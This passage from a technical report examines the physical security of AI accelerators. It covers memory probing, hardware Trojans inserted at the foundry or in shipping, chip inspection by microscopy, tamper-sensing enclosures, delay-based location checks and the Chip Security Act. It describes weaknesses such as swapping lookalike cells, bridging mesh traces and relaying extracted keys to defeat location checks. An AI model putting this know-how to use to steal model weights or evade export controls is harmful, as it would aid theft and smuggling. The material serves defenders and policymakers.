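These certificates prove that an organization once registered a chip, but not where the chip is today. If someone extracts the key from a server before the cloud company buys it, or during a few minutes in the data center, reports forged with that key will carry a registered number. Sakurai excludes attackers with access to the organization's own machines from the threat model, and suggests resetting a server's attestation data when the server arrives. The certificates therefore protect customers of an honest, careful operator from impostors, but don't protect anyone from the operator itself.

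### GDDR traces and HBM

Data in GPU memory is in plaintext on the H100 and may be on Blackwell. Where it is, an attacker with a probe on the memory wouldn't need a dictionary to read it.

GDDR is the more exposed of the two. This matters most for the RTX PRO 6000 because the card supports confidential computing. Even in confidential mode, its weights and prompts may pass a few millimeters from the surface of the operator's own board.

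Recording them would still be much harder than tapping DDR5. The memory chips are soldered down, so there is no socket for an interposer. Each data line on this card carries about 28 gigabits per second, around five times the rate of the DDR5 in recent servers, and extra wire can easily corrupt such a fast signal. The GPU also spreads its data over many chips, so an attacker who could watch only one would get fragments of a prompt. Weights are more vulnerable, because the GPU reads them again for every token and a patient attacker could move the probe from chip to chip between recordings.

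HBM has no exposed traces because its wiring is inside the chip package. On the H100, about 5,000 data lines connect the processor to its five memory stacks through a slab of silicon. This slab is also called an interposer, but it is a normal part of the chip. An attacker would have to open the package and reach those microscopic wires while keeping the chip running, or try to read the stacks separately before their contents fade.

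The three attacks of 2025 and DDRop all targeted main memory, so none demonstrates the theft of weights or prompts from GDDR or HBM. Their lack of encryption is a design weakness, but it is not known how much skill it takes to exploit. The 2019 figure of $170,000 for tapping main memory is a reason not to assume that attacks on GDDR and HBM will stay too difficult. For now, an operator can steal a customer's model more easily through the server's memory sockets, by using a forged CPU report to obtain the key to the weights before the weights reach the GPU.

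## Chips and boards altered before delivery, and how inspection finds them

The attackers in the previous section fitted interposers to servers already in use. An attacker who handles the hardware before delivery can alter it while the buyer is still unable to guard it. The change could be a few transistors inside the processor or an extra part on the board. Inspectors have fairly good methods for finding the extra part but much weaker ones for finding the transistors.

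### From design file to loading dock

NVIDIA designs the H100, but other companies make it. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (chip factory), produces the processor, memory companies supply the HBM, and other firms assemble and ship the boards and servers.

| Stage | What someone could alter | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The circuit description | Access to the designer's files, or to a supplier of circuit blocks or design software |
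| Foundry | Logic cells in the layout; the chemistry of single transistors | Access to the layout files; for the chemistry, control of production steps |
| Packaging | An extra chip, or a substituted memory stack | Parts that fit and work, and help inside the packaging plant |
| Board assembly | Added or swapped components, rerouted connections | A soldering workshop, and knowledge of which signals matter |
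| Firmware loading | Firmware of the GPU, the BMC or the voltage regulators | Access to the storage chips; for signed firmware, also a signing key or a flaw in the check |
| Shipping | Anything on the board, or the whole unit | Time alone with the crate, and convincing labels |

An attacker who alters the design or the foundry's files changes every chip made from them, so early attacks reach more victims. A later attack, such as tampering with a machine in a warehouse, affects only that machine, so it is easier to aim at a particular customer.

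One person may be enough to carry out a foundry attack. Chip designers build most logic from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made circuits of a few transistors each. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that someone who can edit the layout, either at the foundry or while the layout is on its way there, could swap one cell for another from the same library. Normal production would then build the altered chip without anyone else's help.

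Shipping records have gaps too. In November 2026, the server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, the company had shipped them to Malaysia about a year earlier and did not know how they got to China. The case concerns export controls, not tampering, but a manufacturer that doesn't know where a server has been also can't tell who opened it, and opening it would not change the serial number.

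### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan usually has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger fires when some condition is met, such as a certain input or a counter reaching its limit. The payload then causes harm, for example by changing a result or making a security check pass. The chip works normally until the trigger fires.

*FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a laboratory Trojan in an AI accelerator. FINN is a tool that turns a neural network into a circuit for an FPGA, and the Trojan enters the circuit when FINN generates code for the network's last layer. Its counter-based trigger can be periodic or persistent, and its three possible payloads raise, lower or swap scores in the network's output. All six combinations ran on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board, and reduced the network's accuracy as intended, with almost no loss of speed. The checks in the design process did not detect the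 Trojan. Comparing the weights with the original file would not reveal it either, because the attack does not change them.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the Trojan between the model and the chip. The attacker alters the model's weights so that a chosen input produces an unusual value inside the network. The circuit added to the chip can be very small because it only has to compare a few bits to recognize that value. The attacker needs access to both the weights and the hardware, which is plausible when a company sells a camera with its model built in. Buyers of data-center GPUs load their own models later, often several different ones, so an attacker at the foundry couldn't know which value to look for.

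On a general-purpose GPU, the security processors are probably a better target, because they do the same job whatever model the customer runs. Dorschel and colleagues designed such a Trojan for Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses in its security chip. The Trojan swaps cells that have opposite functions. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 if they match. Three XOR-XNOR swaps in one version of the core, or two swaps between inverters and buffers in another, made the core treat every program as fully privileged.

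This Trojan required no changes to the wiring. The researchers laid it out and simulated it but did not have the chip made. It also has no trigger, so any test that tries a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that stays hidden until it receives a signal would need many more swapped cells.

### Refitted cards and alleged implants

Workshops in China have altered real GPUs on a commercial scale, though for an innocent purpose. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which is too little for many AI models, so the workshops rebuild it with 48 GB. Tom's Hardware describes a kit costing about $142 with a new circuit board that has room for memory chips on both sides. A technician moves the processor and the twelve original memory chips onto this board and adds twelve more at $24 each, bringing the total to about $430. The card's firmware checks at startup that its device ID matches the one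 in the processor, and the technician loads a leaked, modified version of that firmware.

Buyers of refitted RTX 4080 cards get no factory warranty and, as TweakTown notes, can't know who did the soldering. igor'sLAB reports that Chinese cloud providers already rent out a similar card, based on the RTX 4090D and with 48 GB of memory, for $0.03 per hour.

The refits show that a small workshop can replace nearly everything around a GPU, including its firmware, and still deliver a working card. Adding a spying device would also require designing one that works at the speed of the signals. The RTX 4090 is a consumer card with GDDR memory. A workshop can't double an H100's memory in the same way, because the H100's HBM is inside the package.

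No malicious implant in an AI accelerator appears to have been publicly confirmed. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* lists what Trojans in GPUs or TPUs could do, such as corrupting models or extracting information. The best-known allegation concerns ordinary servers. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny components in servers made by Supermicro, as Emarat Al Youm's *ما الذي تخفيه "إنفيديا"؟* (2026) recalls. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. A Chinese agency's claim that NVIDIA's H20 contains backdoors is also unproven. NVIDIA denies it, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*.

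The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring. Attackers usually have easier options, such as software bugs, which is a good reason to think implants are rare. But few buyers take their accelerators apart, and those who do would miss some kinds of change.

### Cameras, X-rays and infrared light

The cheapest inspection is to open the machine, photograph the board and compare the photo with one of a good board. This finds extra components, missing ones and untidy soldering. It would immediately identify the refitted RTX 4090 in Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*, because that card has memory on both sides of a board that resembles an older model's. A photo doesn't show what is under a chip or between the layers of the board, and it can't be used to tell a substituted part from the original if the shape and markings match.

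An ordinary X-ray machine can show solder joints, buried wiring and extra chips within a package, but its images are far too coarse to show transistors. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray tomography can produce much finer images without destroying the chip, but that it has so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back. The light has a wavelength of around 1,000 nanometers, and details much smaller than that blur together. An inspector might notice a large added block this way but would not notice a single swapped cell.

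### Electron microscopes and the design file

A scanning electron microscope can show individual cells. The inspector removes the package, grinds and etches away the silicon from the back, takes thousands of pictures and lines them up with the layout file. Software then compares the two cell by cell. The process destroys the chip, so the inspector has to assume that the other units are the same.

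Endres Puschner and colleagues published a realistic test of this method in 2023. They used four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes (smaller numbers mean newer, denser technology). They couldn't alter finished chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, so one researcher changed the layout files instead. The others then looked for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing where the changes were.

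They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where the detection rate for one type of change was well below the overall average. Dorschel and colleagues list the results for the 24 cases in which one cell replaced another, alongside those of their own method on the same images.

| Process | Swapped cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Swapped cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
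|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method missed half of the swapped cells at 28 nm. Puschner's team hoped that cleaner images and better software would fix this. The new method compares the positions of vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, with those in a typical cell of the same type. It found every swapped cell, but bright specks in the 65 nm images caused thousands of false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues claim fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two.

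A perfect score on this test is less reassuring than it seems, because Puschner's team didn't look for similar-looking cells to swap, though an attacker would. In the 28 nm library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. Nearly all of these pairs consisted of an inverter and a buffer. Sharper images of the same kind can't distinguish the two cells in such a pair. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one pair each, and the 65 nm library had none that matched perfectly.

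Microscopy that reveals the doping of the silicon might distinguish some of these cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. Designers can instead avoid using the lookalike cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm version of Ibex increased its area by 0.013%, its delay by 0.047% and its power use by 0.022%.

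### Newer processes and stacked packages

The H100 is much harder to inspect than any of these chips. TSMC makes it with a process several generations beyond 28 nm, and it has 80 billion transistors, so probably well over a billion cells. At the 2023 rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one.

Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike in newer processes, because tighter packing forces them into a more regular pattern. That is plausible, but they are extrapolating from four libraries, and only the 28 nm one was clearly worse. These studies don't show how many lookalike pairs the H100's library has.

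Stacking chips in one package also makes inspection harder. An HBM stack consists of several memory chips on top of each other, so an inspector has to grind through the upper chips to see the lower ones. An X-ray passes through the whole stack but shows all the layers overlaid in one image. None of the studies above tested stacked chips, so their error rates don't apply to an H100's memory or to the silicon interposer that connects it to the processor.

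### The missing reference

Most inspection methods compare a suspect unit with one known to be good, which engineers call a golden sample. If someone altered the layout before the foundry made its masks (the stencils that print the circuit), no good chip exists. Comparing two H100s would then reveal no difference, because both would contain the Trojan.

The design file is a better reference in that case, but only its owner has it. A cloud company that buys H100s can't compare them with NVIDIA's layout unless NVIDIA shares it, and NVIDIA presumably doesn't have the full layouts of other companies' memory chips. The file also doesn't help if the Trojan was already in the design, for example in a block the designer bought from a supplier. Puschner's team and Dorschel and colleagues both assume the design is free of Trojans, so their methods would miss one like this.

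The 2026 method avoids part of the problem by building its reference from the chip itself. Foundries don't always show designers what is inside a standard cell, so the researchers photograph 50 copies of each type and keep the vias that appear in most of them. A few swapped cells can't affect this majority vote much, but the vote is less reliable for types with only a handful of copies on the chip.

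A buyer can check boards for tampering by comparing units from different distributors or production dates, since an attacker is less likely to have altered them all in the same way. But manufacturers also change parts for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage, so a difference justifies asking questions but doesn't prove tampering.

### Electrical fingerprints, functional tests and firmware hashes

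A Trojan draws some current and slightly delays any signal it taps. Inspectors can look for these effects without destroying the chip, using the same measurements that attackers use to steal weights. But the effects are hard to detect because no two chips are identical, even from the same wafer. The power use of two untampered chips can differ by several percent, while a Trojan with 1,000 transistors would make up one 80-millionth of an H100's transistors. A magnetic probe over a small area increases the Trojan's share of the signal, but the inspector has to scan the whole chip. A swapped cell may be almost undetectable, since it adds no circuit.

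Electrical tests work better on boards. A component attached to a signal line changes how the line carries a pulse, creating an extra echo that an instrument can detect. This test could find an implant hidden between the layers of a board, where a camera can't see it, but it would probably miss a substituted chip with the same electrical behavior as the original.

Functional tests feed the accelerator known inputs and check its answers. They detect Trojans that are always on and some that are triggered by simple counters, but they are nearly useless against rare triggers. If a Trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Dorschel and colleagues still recommend routine functional and electrical tests because they are cheaper than microscopy.

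Hashes catch altered firmware in the parts that attestation covers, but a malicious circuit doesn't change any hash. The BMC and other programmable parts on the board need separate checks.

### How many units to test

Microscopy destroys each chip it examines, and inspecting a board carefully takes time, so buyers can test only a sample. If a fraction p of a large shipment is altered and the buyer tests n units at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of the shipment is altered, testing 300 units gives a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding one.

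| Share altered | Chance of finding one in 300 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

For a 95% chance of finding an altered unit, the buyer needs roughly 3/p tests. The case in the last row is impractical, because finding one altered unit in a shipment of 10,000 with that probability would mean testing 95% of them. If each test destroys a $30,000 unit, even 300 tests cost $9 million.

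The formula also assumes that the test never misses an altered unit. If the test catches only half of them, as the 2023 method did with a single swapped cell at 28 nm, p becomes p/2. The 95% in the first row then falls to 78%, and the buyer needs about 600 tests to get back to 95%.

Sampling therefore suits some attacks much better than others. A Trojan in the foundry's masks is in every chip, so p is 1 and the buyer needs to examine only one, if the method can detect the change and there is a trustworthy reference to compare the chip with. An implant meant for a single customer may be in one server out of thousands. Finding it requires quick, non-destructive checks of every unit, such as photographs, X-rays and electrical tests of the board.

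The buyer also has to choose the sample. US prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. According to Fortune (2026), the prosecutors say cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later also fooled a US Department of Commerce audit. If the allegations are true, inspectors could have sampled that warehouse at random and learned nothing about the real servers. Turning on the machines and requesting a signed report from each GPU would have exposed the dummies, although a genuine GPU on an altered board could still pass.

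## Physical entry: seals, sensors and enclosures

A buyer who has checked a server on arrival still needs to know whether anyone opens it later. Tamper evidence, such as a torn label, shows that someone got in. Tamper resistance makes entry hard, for example with a welded case or tough epoxy. Tamper response reacts to entry, usually by erasing keys before the intruder can read them. Many products offer only one of these. A label doesn't slow an intruder, and a steel box without sensors gives no further protection once someone has drilled through it.

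### Seals and meshes

A seal is a label, wire or dab of lacquer across a joint, placed so that opening the case breaks it. To detect tampering, someone has to compare the seal with a record the intruder couldn't change, such as a photograph stored elsewhere.

Intruders can lift labels with heat or solvent, or print new ones. The alleged smugglers used a hair dryer in much the same way on serial-number stickers. Lacquer mixed with glitter is harder to fake because the flakes settle in a random pattern. But even a perfect seal only reveals an entry when someone inspects it, so an intruder who takes the keys on Monday will have had them for four days by a Friday inspection.

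A conductive mesh can trigger an immediate response to tampering. The mesh is a film of long, thin, closely packed traces that the manufacturer wraps around a circuit board and usually embeds in epoxy. A drill that goes through the film cuts a trace or presses two together, and a small controller inside measures the change in resistance.

An intruder can try to bridge part of a trace with a wire before cutting it. If a copper trace has a resistance of 1,000 ohms, bridging 5% of it lowers the resistance to 950. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree, so warming the enclosure by 40°C adds about 157 ohms, three times the drop caused by the bridge. A fixed resistance limit wide enough to allow for that warming would miss the bridge.

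The controller can instead compare two traces that run side by side. Heat affects both equally, so each keeps half of their total resistance. After the bridge, the bridged trace has only 48.7% of the total at any temperature. The intruder would have to bridge both traces by the same amount to hide the change.

### Impedance and radio waves

Inspectors test new boards by sending a signal down a line and measuring the echo, and a built-in sensor can repeat this test every second. The echo depends on impedance, which is a circuit's opposition to a changing signal. On a 50-ohm line, the reflected share of the voltage is (Z − 50)/(Z + 50), where Z is the impedance at the far end. If a probe lowers Z from 50 to 48 ohms, about 2% of the voltage is reflected instead of none. The chip's own activity also changes the impedance of its power supply, so the sensor needs a separate reference for each operating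 state.

Radio sensing covers the whole case. One antenna transmits, and another receives the reflections from the walls, boards and cables. Opening the lid or inserting a metal tool changes these reflections. The method suits hot servers because nothing has to sit between the chip and its cooler. However, the spinning fans also change the reflections, and a thin needle inserted where the signal is weak may change them less than a fan does.

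### Keys from manufacturing differences

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns random manufacturing differences into a number unique to one chip. A common kind uses SRAM, the type of memory in caches. When the power comes on, the two halves of each SRAM cell push it toward opposite values, and a slight mismatch between them decides whether it starts as 0 or 1. Most cells start the same way every time, so the chip can rebuild a key from them at each startup. Because the chip doesn't have to store the key, a thief can't read it from the chip while the power is off.

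Some cells vary, especially when the chip is very hot or cold. Suppose 10% of them start with the wrong value. If the chip takes a majority vote among five cells for each bit, the vote is wrong 0.86% of the time, and a 128-bit key is correct only about a third of the time. With 15 cells per bit, the key fails about once in 230 startups. Products use error-correcting codes that are more efficient than a majority vote, but these also need extra cells.

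An SRAM PUF identifies a chip but doesn't detect when the case is opened. To do both, the manufacturer can use the enclosure as the PUF. The controller measures the capacitance between many pairs of mesh traces and derives the key from these measurements. A hole changes the capacitances, so the controller can't rebuild the key at the next startup, even if the intruder drilled while everything was off. But the error correction that compensates for heat and aging also compensates for the change caused by a small enough hole. While the machine is running, the key is already in memory, so the controller still has to monitor the mesh.

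| Method | What it measures | What else disturbs it | With the power off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Whether someone broke or moved it | Heat, damp, cleaning | Works without power |
| Mesh | Resistance or capacitance of traces | Heat, vibration, aging | Needs a battery |
| Impedance sensor | Reflections in the wiring | Chip activity, heat, worn connectors | Needs a battery; otherwise finds only changes still there at restart |
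| Radio sensor | Reflections inside the case | Fans, loose cables | Needs a battery; otherwise finds only changes still there at restart |
| SRAM PUF | Startup values of memory cells | Heat, aging | Needs nothing |
| Enclosure PUF | Capacitance across the mesh | Heat, aging | Needs nothing; damage blocks the key at restart |

### The levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. It has four levels of physical security.

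| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts, with no special protection against entry |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings, and a casing that hides the parts |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; erasure of keys when someone opens a cover; protection or testing for extreme voltage and temperature |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that trigger erasure after a breach; active protection against extreme voltage and temperature, and against fault injection |

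No AI accelerator appears to have a public certificate at Level 3 or 4. A certificate at a lower level may not cover the memory that holds the weights, because a manufacturer can submit only a cryptographic library or one security block inside a chip. IBM has sold plug-in cryptographic cards with Level 4 certificates under FIPS 140-2, the standard's previous version, but these cards use at most a few tens of watts, compared with 700 for a server H100.

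### From a cut trace to an erased key

Suppose an enclosure surrounds a GPU board, and a 256-bit master key inside it decrypts the model's weights when they arrive from disk. A break-in could then go as follows:

1. The controller, which has its own battery, keeps the master key in a small memory that loses its contents without power. It reads the mesh ten times per second.
2. A drill cuts a trace, and the resistance jumps far beyond its normal range.
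3. The controller takes another reading a few milliseconds later, in case the first was an electrical spike.
4. If that reading is also out of range, the controller overwrites the key, which takes microseconds.
5. It then stops the GPU and clears its memory.

The last step is the hardest on an accelerator because erasing the key makes only the copy on disk useless, while the H100's HBM holds the weights in plaintext. Overwriting 80 GB takes at least 24 milliseconds at the memory's full bandwidth of about 3.35 TB per second. At 700 watts, the overwrite needs about 17 joules, which capacitors inside the enclosure could supply if the intruder cut the power first. Without capacitors, cutting the power stops the memory refreshes and the data fades, usually within seconds in a warm chip but much more slowly in a very cold one. Enclosures therefore often treat extreme cold as an attack too.

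### Missed entries and false erasures

The controller needs a limit for how far a reading can stray from normal before it erases anything. Suppose the mesh readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 ohm, and the controller takes ten per second, or 315 million a year. The table shows what happens if a single reading beyond the limit triggers erasure, and how often a single reading would catch an intrusion that changes the resistance by 6 ohms.

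| Limit | False erasures per enclosure | Chance of catching the intrusion in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ohms | About 180 a year | 84% |
| 6 ohms | About 0.6 a year | 50% |
| 7 ohms | About one in 1,200 years | 16% |

The limit that looks strictest is unusable, but the loosest works better than it seems because the controller checks again every tenth of a second. If the change lasts, the controller would almost certainly catch the intrusion within three seconds, even with a 7-ohm limit.

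Random noise is therefore manageable, but lasting disturbances, such as a failed cooling pump or a rough journey by truck, are worse because they also show up in repeated readings. The mesh also ages, so the controller has to adjust its baseline, and a patient intruder may be able to change the resistance slowly enough that the controller treats the change as aging. With 10,000 enclosures, even one false erasure per enclosure every 100 years means about two a week.

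A false erasure may do little harm if the operator can reload the key from a safe place, so a cloud company could set a sensitive limit. If the chip instead disables itself permanently, each false alarm destroys an expensive unit. Designers can set two limits, so that small changes lock the machine until someone inspects it and large ones erase the key. An intruder who stays between the limits may be able to keep tampering without erasing the key, particularly if nobody comes to inspect the machine.

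### Heat, power, repair and size

Heat is the main reason why engineers can't simply wrap a GPU the way they wrap a small cryptographic card. The temperature difference across a layer of material is

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

where P is the heat passing through, d the thickness, k the thermal conductivity and A the area. Take a half-millimeter polymer mesh with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per meter per degree, typical of plastics. Even if the 700 watts from an H100 spread over 100 square centimeters, the difference would be about 117°C. Directly above the processor, which has an area of about 8 square centimeters, it would exceed 1,000°C.

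Either the metal cooling plate has to form part of the enclosure, or the enclosure has to surround the cooler too. Both designs need openings for coolant or air, which designers can bend or fill with baffles to block a straight probe.

Power delivery involves a similar choice. The chip needs several hundred amps at roughly one volt, and conductors thick enough to carry that current would leave a large gap in the mesh. A 48-volt supply needs only about 15 amps, so it makes sense to put the voltage regulators inside the enclosure. Attackers also can't reach them there to cause glitches, but the regulators add heat.

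Sealing the unit makes repair expensive. If eight GPUs share one enclosure, replacing a worn connector means erasing the keys for all eight and possibly discarding the mesh. With smaller enclosures, each repair affects fewer GPUs, but the fast links between GPUs need more openings and must be encrypted outside the enclosure. For NVIDIA's rack of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs, a guarded room may be the only practical enclosure.

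### When the owner is the intruder

All of these measures depend on an owner who wants the alarm to work, and the owner of export-controlled chips may not. Such an owner can open the chips in a private laboratory, practice on several, and ignore any seal that no inspector will see. An alarm sent to the building's guards is useless in this case, so either the chip's own protection has to hold or somebody outside has to notice that the chip is missing.

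A seller that can't inspect its chips in person needs another way to find out where they are. In December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that computers with his company's chips had been smuggled into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted any and described the culprit as "our customers' customers' customer". He also said that NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, but that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

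### Location from signal delay

A delay-based check uses a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The distance d therefore can't exceed

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time. If the answer arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal had half a millisecond in each direction, so the chip that signed it is within about 150 km.

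A fast answer proves that the chip is near, because the owner can't remove delay. A slow answer can still come from a nearby chip, because the owner can add delay and some delay is normal. Light travels at about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip 100 km away may well take 3 milliseconds to answer. That answer only shows that the chip is within 450 km.

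For export controls, a loose bound on a chip's distance is often enough. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or anywhere further north. Hanoi is much closer to the Chinese border, so a check there needs a nearby landmark and a very fast answer. If the chip spends 5 milliseconds calculating a signature before it answers, the bound grows by 750 km. Designers can avoid this by timing a quick exchange of prearranged secret bits and having the chip sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

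The check's main weakness is that it locates the key rather than the GPU. An owner who extracts a GPU's private key can put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia and move the GPU to China. The computer answers every challenge quickly and correctly, so the landmark can't distinguish it from the GPU. Leaving the key in the GPU and relaying messages to China doesn't work, because the round trip takes too long. Buhren and Krachenfels extracted such keys from AMD server CPUs. No similar theft of an H100's key appears to be public, but the method depends on such theft remaining difficult.

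Disabling the location check is easier. The owner can uninstall the software, block its connection or run the GPU offline. The GPU then sends no location at all, which also happens when it breaks or sits in a warehouse. A missing report is useful if somebody follows it up with a visit. The chip keeps working unless it needs a reply in order to run.

### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA's own tool started as an optional GPU monitoring service, described in December 2025 as a program that customers install themselves and that reports on their GPUs but can't change their settings. NVIDIA also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a news report from the same period, cites an NVIDIA official who said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to NVIDIA's servers, about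 as well as other internet services can.

The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. It checks signed measurements of each GPU's firmware daily or on demand, but NVIDIA supports this only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The evidence that a report comes from a particular GPU is probably weaker for an H100. NVIDIA has published the installed program's code, so customers can see what data leaves their machines.

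On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for non-U.S. "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines delays with other technical measurements. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and NVIDIA said it would also keep visiting customers' sites.

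A distributor with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would gladly install Nvidia's tool if it helped honest buyers get approval. He was more worried about the US government's new license rules for the region, which had added another layer of checks for customers who had already passed screening.

NVIDIA hasn't said what happens to a company that refuses to run its location-tracking software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software can't switch off a smuggled GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A smuggler who already has the chips can also choose not to run it. It therefore works best on customers who want to keep buying from NVIDIA, because they have something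 to lose if their GPUs stop reporting.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking for exported AI chips, but Congress had not passed it as of early December 2026. Members introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). The Senate's version of the annual defense bill includes it, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it by November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for the chip measures that members want in the final defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico).

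News reports disagree about whether the bill requires tracking. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says that chipmakers would have to track their processors' locations, while ZDNet Korea says the bill doesn't force them to add tracking technology. The confusion comes from differences between versions of the bill. A version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's text from March 2026 instead asks for reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether a chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department would choose among permitted methods, which include delay-based checks, periodic inspections and company certifications.

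Supporters argue that the government loses track of these chips once they leave the country. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* calls location checks an extra layer of accountability. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about his account. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that delay checks were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

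The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other opponents worry more about sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US controls. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* also expect mandatory tracking to discourage export deals.

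Location checks are hard to call infeasible now that NVIDIA runs a location tool on 100,000 GPUs, but it is still fair to call them untested, because those GPUs mostly belong to customers who chose to install the tool. The satellite comparison gives real reason to worry about foreign buyers' trust. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence for that worry, since they come from years of outright sales restrictions, which affect Chinese buyers far more than a location check would.

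The bill also has critics who think it is too weak. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. She also considers the deadlines too long, since up to a year could pass before exported chips need a mechanism. A later text, from the House Rules Committee (2026), would let the government require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm what it should.

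### Licenses and off-switches

Even a perfect location check does not stop a smuggled chip from running. Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced processors would need a license to operate. He had already suggested in 2025 that unlicensed chips should be prevented from starting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes this as much harder than locating chips.

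RAND researchers outlined a version of this in 2024 that doesn't need a permanent connection. The chip does a set amount of work, then stops until its owner supplies a new license signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. They also proposed a "fixed set", which would limit fast communication to a small group of chips so that owners couldn't combine thousands of them to train a large model. Both ideas depend on the owner being unable to reset the counter, replace the key that checks the signatures, or skip the check with a voltage glitch. That is a strong assumption, given that researchers have glitched the Tegra X2's voltage with one transistor.

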